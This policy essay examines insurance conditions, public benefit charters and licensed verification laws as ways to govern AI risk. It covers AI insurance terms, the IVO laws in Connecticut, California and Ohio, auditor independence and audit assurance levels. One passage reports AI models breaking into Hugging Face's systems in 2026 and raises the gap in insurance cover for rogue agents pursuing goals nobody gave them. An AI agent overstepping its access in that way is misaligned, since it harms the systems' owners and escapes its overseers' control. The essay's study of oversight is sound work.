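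Nobody outside xAI seems to have had both the power and the desire to stop it from giving up its public benefit status. The company had no known equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, and Musk controlled it. For more than a year, customers and staff who cared about the status could not react to its loss unless they happened to check the records. The case is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose listing brings much more disclosure and whose trust has some power over the board.

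### Adding a safety requirement

A developer could be both a B Corp and a Delaware public benefit corporation and still cut its outside testing from four weeks to one. Its directors would have to consider the public in making that decision, but neither B Lab's standards nor Delaware law would set how much testing they must do.

A Delaware public benefit corporation can use its charter or bylaws to require a periodic third-party certificate on how well it promotes its public benefit. For example, a developer whose stated benefit is safe AI could require an outside auditor to certify each year that specialists had tested every new model for at least four weeks before release. Management could not then drop the testing just by editing a safety policy.

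The requirement would be strongest in the charter, because directors can often change bylaws on their own. A charter amendment would need the board's approval and a shareholder vote, and at a listed company both would be public. The choice of certificate would matter just as much, because ISO/IEC 42001 alone would not protect the four weeks of testing.

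## How insurance conditions shape what a company does

An insurer can impose a safety requirement without a change to a company's charter by refusing to pay claims if the company drops a safeguard. How strongly this deters the company depends on what the insurer checks and how large a loss it has agreed to cover.

### From application to renewal

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model instead of human valuers to value homes before it lends against them. It applies for an AI insurance policy with a $10 million limit and a $500,000 deductible. This example is invented, but Munich Re uses a similar bank to illustrate its AI insurance.

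According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, which the customer must answer to get cover. The bank might have to say who can approve a change to the model and whether anyone reviews the model's valuations. The bank answers that a qualified valuer reviews every valuation above $1 million.

The insurer may not check this answer until the bank makes a claim. In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain that waiting saves insurers a lot of money. If an insurer has 1,000 customers and a thorough investigation costs $20,000, investigating every application would cost $20 million. If only 20 make a claim, investigating those claims costs $400,000.

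A false answer can therefore go unnoticed for years and then leave the bank without any cover. If the answer mattered to the insurer's decision to sell the policy or to its price, the insurer can rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. The bank would then have no cover even for a loss on a cheap home that no valuer was supposed to review. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that an insurer could abuse this power by asking vague questions on purpose, so that it can later call an answer false, though courts can punish insurers who act in bad faith.

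The bank and the insurer also have to agree on what counts as a failure of the model. Munich Re's AI policies pay out when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The insurer Mosaic, which offers up to €15 million of this cover with Munich Re, sets the threshold separately for each model, its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette. The bank's policy might allow the model to overvalue up to 3% of homes by more than a tenth. If it overvalues 5% by that much, the insurer pays for the resulting losses, and nobody has to prove that the bank was careless. Munich Re has backed a similar guarantee for software that estimates the condition of electric car batteries (Carrier Management, 2022).

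A measurable threshold gives the insurer a strong reason to test the model before setting a price. It may also lead customers to test less. Munich Re tells AI vendors that its guarantee can shorten the sales process by sparing their customers a long trial. Skipping the trial is efficient if the insurer's tests are at least as good, but the customer usually knows more about how it will use the product.

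The deductible leaves the first $500,000 of any loss with the bank, so the bank still has a reason to catch small errors.

A policy that covers only a declared model can give the insurer some control over upgrades. If a bank declared version 3 of its model and wants to switch to version 4 in June, it may have to tell the insurer first or go without cover, and the insurer can ask for new tests before it agrees. For a company that changes its models every few weeks, this could be one of the most demanding terms in the policy.

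Other terms determine which accidents the insurer has a reason to prevent. AXA XL sells companies that build their own generative AI an endorsement, or policy addition, that covers tampering with training data, negligent failure to get permission for material used in training, and liability under the EU's AI Act. A developer that knowingly copied books without permission would probably have trouble claiming, because the endorsement covers negligent failures to get permission, not deliberate ones. CSIS notes that companies with their own models are easier to insure, because underwriters can check their training data and testing.

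Definitions can also leave out the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. One policy form quoted by Bloomberg Law defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives", which might not describe an agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Many cyber policies refer to the actions of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a review of the incident advised security chiefs to check how their policies define the word. An insurer that will never pay for rogue agents has no financial reason to ask how a customer controls them.

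Suppose the bank told the truth in January but dismissed its valuers in June. The insurer may be unable to rescind the policy, because the answer was true when the bank gave it. The insurer could refuse a claim on a $2 million home that nobody reviewed if the policy made the review a condition of cover. If the review appeared only in the application, the insurer might have to pay, depending on the wording and local law. A customer that wants to know whether its AI supplier's insurance enforces a safeguard should ask to see the policy's conditions rather than the application.

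The insurer could also check during the year, for example by asking for the valuers' reports every quarter. After a loss, its claims staff investigate what happened. Most policies require the customer to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, so the bank could lose cover if it knew the model was failing and kept using it. At renewal, the insurer can raise the price, add a condition or decline to continue. It can do this even without a claim if it has discovered that the bank dropped a safeguard, but by then the bank may have gone months without its valuers.

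### What a safeguard is worth to the insurer

Consider another invented example. An AI company has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, and a safeguard that costs $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The company has a liability policy with a $50 million limit, and any accident would use up the whole limit. The safeguard reduces the insurer's expected payout by

(0.04 − 0.01) × $50 million = $1.5 million a year.

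Whether the company buys the safeguard depends on how the insurer sets the premium. The table excludes the insurer's expenses and profit, and uses a flat premium of $1.25 million, which would cover expected claims if half the insurer's customers had the safeguard.

| Yearly figures | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected payout | $2 million | $0.5 million |
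| Company's cost if the premium follows risk | $2 million | $1.5 million, including the safeguard |
| Company's cost if the premium is flat | $1.25 million | $2.25 million, including the safeguard |

Buying the safeguard saves the company $500,000 a year if its premium depends on its risk, but if the premium is flat, the safeguard adds $1 million to the company's costs and the insurer keeps the benefit.

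An insurer that charges a flat premium can still make a safeguard a condition of cover. For example, a company could save $1 million a year by secretly dropping the safeguard, but it would face a 4% chance of an accident, after which the insurer might discover the breach and refuse to pay $50 million. If the insurer is certain to discover the breach, the expected loss is $2 million and the company should keep the safeguard. If the chance of discovery is below one half, the expected loss is less than $1 million and dropping the safeguard saves money on average. Checks during the year would strengthen the condition because the insurer could act on a breach without waiting for an accident.

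The limit matters even more when an accident could be very large. If the accident did $5 billion of harm, the safeguard would be worth

0.03 × $5 billion = $150 million a year

to society. It would still be worth only $1.5 million to the insurer, because the insurer never pays more than $50 million. A different safeguard that cut the risk by the same amount for $20 million a year would be a bargain for the public, but no insurer with a $50 million limit would offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

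The company has its own reasons to avoid a $5 billion accident. If it owns $1 billion, the safeguard saves it an expected $30 million a year, so it should be willing to spend $20 million on the safeguard. The $50 million policy barely changes this. The company would still lose everything it owns in the accident, so being insured doesn't make it much more careless, and the insurer's discount adds only $1.5 million to the $30 million. The policy has far more influence over accidents that cost $50 million or less.

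### The argument over regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the best-known case for insurers as regulators, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do and have a stronger reason to judge it correctly, because they lose money when they misjudge it. Competition also encourages insurers to look for cheap safeguards. In the example above, a rival that never asked about the safeguard, and whose customers all went without it, would have to charge $2 million to cover its expected claims. An insurer that required the safeguard could charge $800,000 and keep $300,000 of that after expected claims. Its customer would pay $1.8 million in total, including the safeguard, which is $200,000 less than the rival would charge.

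Insurers can also give advice that customers would struggle to find elsewhere. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings. The law may require only that a company take reasonable care, but an insurer can tell it which tests to run.

An insurer may even pay for safety measures that benefit people other than the customer who installs them. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter protects other people's cars too. A driver has no reason to pay for protecting other people's cars, but an insurer that covers many cars in the same city does. Insurers often gave a 20% discount to drivers who installed a transmitter.

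Kenneth Abraham thinks fears about the insurability of AI are exaggerated, but he is much less optimistic about insurers as regulators. He and Daniel Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do to reduce risk only offsets risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose a group of companies would have 10 accidents a year without insurance. Once insured, they become less careful and have 14. Their insurer then adds deductibles and inspections, which bring the number down to 12. The insurer can truthfully claim to have prevented two accidents a year, but there are still two more than there would have been without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control and think insurers rarely achieve more.

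Critics also point to insurers that charge too little in order to win customers, or help customers avoid liability through box-ticking exercises.

Trout accepts that the right comparison is with a world without insurance. In the example, he would count insurance as a success only if it brought the number of accidents below 10. He argues that this happens when companies were taking too little care before they bought insurance, since an insurer then has more to correct. A company might take too little care because it could never pay for a catastrophe, is racing competitors, or has overconfident founders. Trout thinks all three reasons apply to frontier developers. The insurer also has to monitor its customers and enforce its terms well enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout now works for AIUC, though he completed the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

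Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that harm people who aren't the company's customers. He expects it to do much less for small accidents and for accidents that harm customers, because the company already loses business when its product fails. Munich Re, however, describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent, low-severity losses, such as ordinary model errors, which by Trout's reasoning are where insurance helps least. Losses from the catastrophes he describes would far exceed the coverage limit of any AI policy now on sale.

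Abraham and Schwarcz's comparison seems to be the right one, and Trout's answer to it is persuasive as theory. Whether insurers do the necessary monitoring is an empirical question, and their record varies greatly by type of insurance.

### Car and workplace insurance

Car insurance is the most encouraging case. American car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. Car insurers have rated vehicles for more than 50 years, often by stricter standards than the government's, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue. Insurers also lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Trout says these efforts contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. Better roads, seat belt laws and emergency medicine contributed too, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from insurers.

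Car insurers influenced manufacturers even though they mostly insured drivers. A driver's insurer has no contract with the manufacturer and can't order it to strengthen a roof, but it can publish a rating that reduces the manufacturer's sales. Insurers of AI deployers are in a similar position with frontier developers. They could jointly fund a laboratory to test the main models for errors their customers care about, such as leaking data, and publish the results. But a bad rating would hurt a frontier developer less than a car manufacturer, because deployers have only a few models to choose from. AI insurers also have few past losses to study, unlike car insurers, which learn from a large number of crashes every year.

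Workplace insurance also has a good record. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries and required them to insure. Trout reports that insurers' inspectors and engineers then worked on safer machinery and practices, and that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Like the figure for road deaths, this is a before-and-after comparison, and factories changed in many other ways over those two decades. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own injury record, especially at larger firms. These premiums followed risk, like the one in the example above, and they worked where injuries were common enough for insurers to tell careful employers from careless ones.

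### Directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance may be a better comparison for frontier developers, because insurers must judge how well a company is run. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed 41 people in the American D&O market between 2004 and 2006, including 21 underwriters from 14 companies. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), they report that underwriters tried to charge badly run companies more. Underwriters cared more about a company's "culture" and "character" than about formal matters such as board structure.

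Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers seem to have lost interest in how a company behaved once they had sold it a policy. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) finds that they did not monitor how customers were run while the policy was in force, and did not manage the cost of defending lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2007) contrasted them with property and workplace insurers, who do make safety measures a condition of cover. D&O insurers' attempt to charge by risk may also have failed. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on a later book by Baker and Griffith, summarizes the book as finding that D&O premiums did not vary with risk.

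The insurance also paid nearly all of the financial penalty. Baker and Griffith cite an estimate that about 96% of settlements in shareholder class actions fell within the typical company's cover. They also cite a study that found outside directors had paid damages from their own pockets after a trial only once since 1980.

Baker and Griffith think directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers do little to supervise companies partly because managers choose the policy and shareholders pay for it. An executive has little reason to buy a policy that lets an insurer supervise him, even if supervision would save the company money. In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) argues instead that insurers tolerate terrible governance because they can recover their losses from the same customer later. For example, an insurer that pays a $20 million claim might charge an extra $4 million a year for the next five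 years. The company then pays for its own misconduct, but the money comes from shareholders, possibly after the responsible executives have left. Verstein proposes that the law make companies change D&O insurers regularly, so that insurers could no longer count on those later premiums.

This record is a reason to doubt David Sacks's idea that D&O insurance could help enforce an industry agreement on AI safety. Insurers could carry out his proposal without monitoring companies, by looking for ignored safety reports after a lawsuit. But they would then have to refuse claims from executives whose companies they hope to keep as customers.

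### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI insurance because it also covers software that changes quickly. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but did little to make computer systems more secure.

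They blame shallow checks by cyber insurers, which relied mainly on long questionnaires that miss important details. For example, a company can truthfully answer that it requires employees to confirm each login on a second device, but have forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts, and an attacker needs only one of them. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A retailer that spent heavily on security could therefore pay the same premium as a careless retailer of the same size.

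Insurers could have inspected their customers more closely, but competition discouraged it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe pressure from brokers and customers to keep assessments light. A company that can choose between a two-week technical inspection and a rival insurer's questionnaire will often choose the questionnaire. This seriously weakens Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, which relies on competition to reward insurers that find good safeguards. Competition rewards those insurers only when they can measure a safeguard cheaply enough to charge less to customers who have it.

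The weakness became expensive in 2019 and 2020, when insurance claims rose sharply for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers had not expected the increase, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Some insurers' methods may have made the problem worse. They supplied lawyers to oversee investigations after an attack, and the lawyers sometimes kept findings out of written records so that nobody could use them in court. As a result, insurers didn't always know which defences had been in place when an attack succeeded, and lost much of the information they needed to set better requirements. CSIS also cites Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism that insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

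The two articles don't compare the number of attacks on insured and uninsured companies, so they are better evidence about insurers' methods than about the results. But the criticism of the methods is convincing, and several of the same conditions hold for AI. Companies often don't have to report failures, insurers lack technical staff, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff do, however, expect insurers to manage the risks of self-driving cars fairly well, because crashes are visible and frequent. They also accept that narrow guarantees of a model's performance, such as Munich Re's policies, can work, but point out that these don't address the wider safety risks.

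### What AI insurers could do differently

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of depending on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some safeguards to require from customers, such as a second login check and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. If the bank in the first example had an insurer like this, it could not expect its dismissal of the valuers in June to go unnoticed until the next claim.

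AI insurers could start with this kind of monitoring, and AIUC-1's quarterly tests are already an attempt at it. Trout argues that AI is easier to test than many earlier technologies were. An insurer can't cause a nuclear accident as a test, but it can cheaply send a customer's chatbot thousands of hostile messages. He also expects fewer of the problems that intelligent attackers cause, because many AI failures are accidents.

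This reply is strong for AI products already in use but weaker for the most advanced models, which insurers may be unable to test if the developer restricts access. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that restricted releases and outdated public tests leave insurers unable to evaluate frontier models. An insurer could make access a condition of cover, but the developer would agree only if it wanted the cover enough.

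Trout also replies that even crude prices have some effect. If premiums rise with a company's size, a company that deploys more AI pays more, which discourages excessive growth. The effect is probably small at current prices. For example, if a premium were set at 0.2% of revenue, a company that doubled its sales from $500 million to $1 billion would pay $2 million instead of $1 million. Few companies would give up $500 million in sales to avoid paying $1 million more for insurance. A premium based only on size also gives the company no reason to choose a safer way of growing.

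Trout and his critics agree that insurers need better information about failures and that they may need a law to get it. If AI companies had to report serious incidents, an insurer could compare customers with and without a particular safeguard, and lawyers would find it harder to hide the results. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring such reports for cybersecurity, ten years after the government's roundtable on cyber insurance.

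## Laws that give certification a legal effect

A legislature can make a certificate more valuable by giving it weight in court, so that losing it makes a company easier to sue. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against safety outcomes the government sets. Connecticut and California passed laws on IVOs in 2026, but neither gives companies much protection from lawsuits.

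### How licensed verification is meant to work

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines. In the full version of the model, the state first sets the outcome it wants, for example that such chatbots give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 10,000. Private verifiers apply for licences and explain how they would test for that outcome. The company then pays a licensed verifier of its choice to test the chatbot. If the chatbot passes, the verifier keeps monitoring it and can withdraw its approval. If the chatbot's advice later injures a patient and the patient sues, the company can use the verification in its defence.

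Gabriel Weil, a law professor, describes the model's origins in his essay for AI Frontiers. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned that version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. Competing verifiers could change their tests as the technology changes.

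Much of the support for IVOs is connected to Fathom. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill, and Fathom also testified for a similar bill in Ohio. Fathom sponsored the CSIS study that recommends licensing IVOs, and Greg Allen of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center testified at the same Ohio hearing. CSIS may be right that verifiers could provide information that insurers lack, but its recommendation is not independent support for Fathom's idea.

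### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has enacted the law closest to the full model. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot programme with up to five verifiers. The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

The state mostly reviews standards that the verifiers propose, although Fathom describes the verifiers as checking whether products meet "safety standards set by the state". Each applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent, defines an acceptable level of risk for each, and suggests measurements and targets. One verifier might allow the medical chatbot one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, and another might allow one in 1,000. Unless the department rejected the looser proposal, the company could choose the verifier that made it.

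The act gives a verified company modest help in court. If someone sues the company over an injury or property damage, it can present the verification as evidence if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The act does not require the court to presume that the company was careful, and the company can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. The company loses this help if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important, or failed to make a correction that the verifier required.

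American courts already treat compliance with an industry standard as some evidence of care, so a company might have been able to show its test results to a jury even without the act. The main benefit of the act is probably that the company can be certain the court will admit them.

The act handles changes to a verified model better. A verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the company materially changes the model's training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. For example, if the hospital chatbot's maker began offering it directly to the public, the verifier would have to reconsider its approval.

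The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the section takes effect. In that time it must approve verifiers, who must then examine some models. A lawsuit over a verified model would probably take longer than 15 months, so the department may have little evidence of the programme's effect in court when it does the evaluation.

### What happened to California's liability shield

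In April 2025, California's SB 813 would have given "civil immunity" for harms caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Later versions offered much less protection, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | Effect of a passed check in court |
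|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence to claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Apparently no presumption |
| Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The audit is relevant evidence |

The bill the governor signed on 9 September 2026 no longer included the liability shield. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A jury can consider that the medical chatbot passed an audit and still find the company careless.

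The legislature also removed the state's role in deciding what counts as safe. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the mid-2026 version of the bill required a state commission to write both minimum standards and stricter "advanced safety standards". Amendments on 24 August deleted the commission and its standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the deletion but still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

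The remaining provisions mainly set up a system for approving verifiers. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for verifiers' expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending verifiers that don't meet them. Companies don't have to use a verifier. The court rule covers audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer has to write any safety standards, so lawyers may argue about which standards count.

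A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must first join a state registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

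AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe in their report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. For instance, if a developer refused to let auditors see unreleased models that were within the audit's scope, they would have to mention the refusal. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, so a customer or an insurer would have to ask the company for a copy.

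AB 1405 prohibits auditors from examining their own work and from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have prohibited them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

### Ohio's presumption and how a company loses it

Ohio's HB 628 is the most complete draft law for licensed verification with strong legal protection. It has made little visible progress. *House Bill 628* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2026) lists three committee hearings in March 2026 and none since.

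Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license each verifier for particular risks, but only after finding that the verifier was independent of the AI industry and that its plan would reduce those risks to an acceptable level. Companies could choose whether to seek verification. A verifier would have to withdraw its approval from a company that refused to cooperate with monitoring, ignored a required correction or broke its own AI governance policy.

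Suppose a verifier has approved the medical chatbot for the risk of dangerous advice, and the chatbot then tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. If the patient sues, the court would presume that the company was not liable. To overcome that presumption, the patient would have to prove that the company committed misconduct listed in the bill and that this misconduct caused the injury. The listed misconduct includes acting recklessly, misleading the verifier, hiding a newly discovered risk and failing to make a required correction. The patient would have to prove both points by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not".

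Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a company that designed its chatbot carelessly would keep the presumption if it told the verifier everything it had to and followed every instruction. Ohio's presumption would give such a company something close to immunity.

This protection could make losing verification very expensive. In a hypothetical example, a company expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and verification costs it $8 million a year in testing and delays. If the presumption defeated 60% of the claims by value, verification would save $30 million a year, and the company would work hard to keep it. If a passed audit were merely relevant evidence, as in California, and reduced damages by 5%, it would save $2.5 million, less than verification costs. The company would then be better off without verification, unless customers or insurers insisted on it.

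A serious drawback of Ohio's approach is that injured people don't receive the $30 million that the company saves. Weil writes in AI Frontiers that a shield also narrows a company's incentives. A company liable for injuries gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, whereas a shielded company gains mainly from the precautions that its verifier requires.

The bill would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. However, the attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem, and would often have good reason to. If a verifier had approved 200 models and one of them injured someone, revoking its licence would also disrupt the companies behind the other 199. Connecticut's rule seems more workable because it lets the state suspend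 a verifier when the harm reveals a material deficiency in its methods.

A verifier in Ohio could also change its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. This would help verifiers keep up with new models, but a weaker test could be in use for half a year before anyone stopped it.

The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term. If so, even a strong presumption might not lead many companies to seek certification at first.

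### Audits that companies cannot decline

Under the Connecticut, California and Ohio texts, a developer that expects to fail certification can decide not to apply and give up the legal benefit. Illinois SB 315 makes audits mandatory, so they can bind even a company that no customer or insurer has pressed to be careful.

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, does not appear to require outside audits. Accounts differ on this, perhaps because an early version of the bill included a yearly one.

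The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It succeeded a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. It had not become law when Weil described it that month.

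Reporting to the government would make these audits much stronger than California's. A developer might ignore a critical report that only its own managers had read, but would find that harder if a federal official had a copy. But the developer would still choose its auditor.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write the technical details. After the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the law that it covers. Regulators can still show that the company broke the law. A company can also show that it complies without following the standard.

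For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including hiring, the company assesses its own system. The maker of the hiring software could therefore follow the standard, declare that its product complied and benefit from the presumption without using an auditor. Outside assessment is mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it under other EU laws. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption.

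The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, which gives companies time to prepare. They were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Frontier models fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Their developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Following that standard would also create a presumption of conformity.

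The European approach makes it harder for a company to pick an easy standard, because the company can't choose among competing definitions of acceptable risk as it might in Connecticut. But where companies assess themselves, regulators have to find false claims on their own.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The central weakness of licensed verification is that the company being checked usually chooses and pays the verifier. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a frontier developer. California's SB 813 forbids verifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result, so the verifier gets its $2 million even if the developer fails. But the developer can hire another verifier the next year, and the first would lose $10 million over the following five years. The fee rule therefore does little to reduce a verifier's fear of losing future work if it fails a client.

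Weil objects in AI Frontiers that AI developers would in effect hire their own referees. He expects verifiers to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did, even though competition is supposed to improve verification. He argues that the same arrangement has worked better for Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products for a fee from manufacturers, because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people a faulty one could hurt, so they want an honest test. A frontier model could do most of its harm to people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to insist on a strict verifier.

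Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. If a verifier would lose all its clients along with its licence, keeping one developer happy may not be worth the risk. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have little need to outsource the work to them. Connecticut is giving the job to a consumer protection department, which must run the pilot "within available appropriations" and may struggle to hire people who can test AI models.

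An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that governments can do a lot about this problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have yearly environmental audits, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. Together with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things over two years:

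- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about one in five.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

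Factories in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This modest reduction came mostly from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

The experiment is strong evidence that the old system corrupted the audits, because chance decided which factories were in each group. It can't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced them all together. Assigning auditors at random might have done much less without the repeated measurements.

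Gujarat's results also weaken Weil's answer to the supporters of licensing. The state made auditors more honest by repeating only a sample of their audits, because any of their readings might be checked. A government could likewise rerun a fifth of a verifier's tests on the medical chatbot. It would need some technical staff, but far fewer than it would need to test every model itself. This would work less well for judgments about how a company is managed, which another inspector can't repeat as easily as a measurement.

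Neither Connecticut's nor California's law requires that verifiers be randomly assigned or paid from a central fund. Adding these requirements to a voluntary system could drive companies away, because a developer might not apply if it expected to be assigned a strict verifier. The factories in Gujarat, by contrast, had to have an audit no matter who conducted it. The reforms therefore seem better suited to mandatory audits, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, than to the voluntary systems that states have enacted.

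Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditing firms, which is stricter than AB 1405. Weil would replace paid verifiers with insurers by making liability insurance compulsory.

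### How much an audit can establish

Even an honest verifier can miss a great deal if the developer controls what it sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence outsiders should place in an audit.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for developers with the most advanced models. An AAL-1 audit of the medical chatbot might test its answers and review the developer's safety documents. An AAL-2 audit might also check those documents against internal records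 and staff interviews.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception. The paper calls for research and early trials to make both levels possible.

It also proposes that audit findings state explicit conditions and expire automatically when those no longer hold. A finding about the chatbot, for example, might expire when the developer replaced the underlying model. Auditors would occasionally review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, in depth. They would also conduct extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and use automated monitoring of the product.

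The contributors include people from Fathom, AIUC and organizations that evaluate AI models, some of which would gain business if audits became common. But the paper acknowledges that today's audits can prove little, which seems unlikely to help sell them.

Its levels suggest that a legislature should be careful about how much protection it gives developers for passing an audit. Under Ohio's bill, a developer that deceived its verifier would keep the presumption unless the injured person could prove both the deception and its role in the injury. A patient suing over a bad dose would struggle to prove deception if professional auditors with access to the developer's records can't rule it out. California's weaker rule lets a jury consider how much the auditors could see.

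## Proposals to make insurance compulsory for frontier developers

Several writers want the law to make frontier developers insure against catastrophes, because judgment-proof companies have too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society

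(0.01 − 0.005) × $100 billion = $500 million a year

in expected harm. But the developer, which can lose only its own $10 billion, would save just $50 million a year and has no financial reason to adopt it.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $80 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay. The measure cuts the premium from $800 million a year to $400 million, and the saving covers the measure's cost.

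This works only if the policy's limit is at least $50 billion, because the measure saves the developer $50 million of its own expected losses plus 0.5% of the limit, and these must add up to at least $300 million. The insurer must also lower the premium when the developer adopts the measure. Otherwise, the developer again gains only $50 million.

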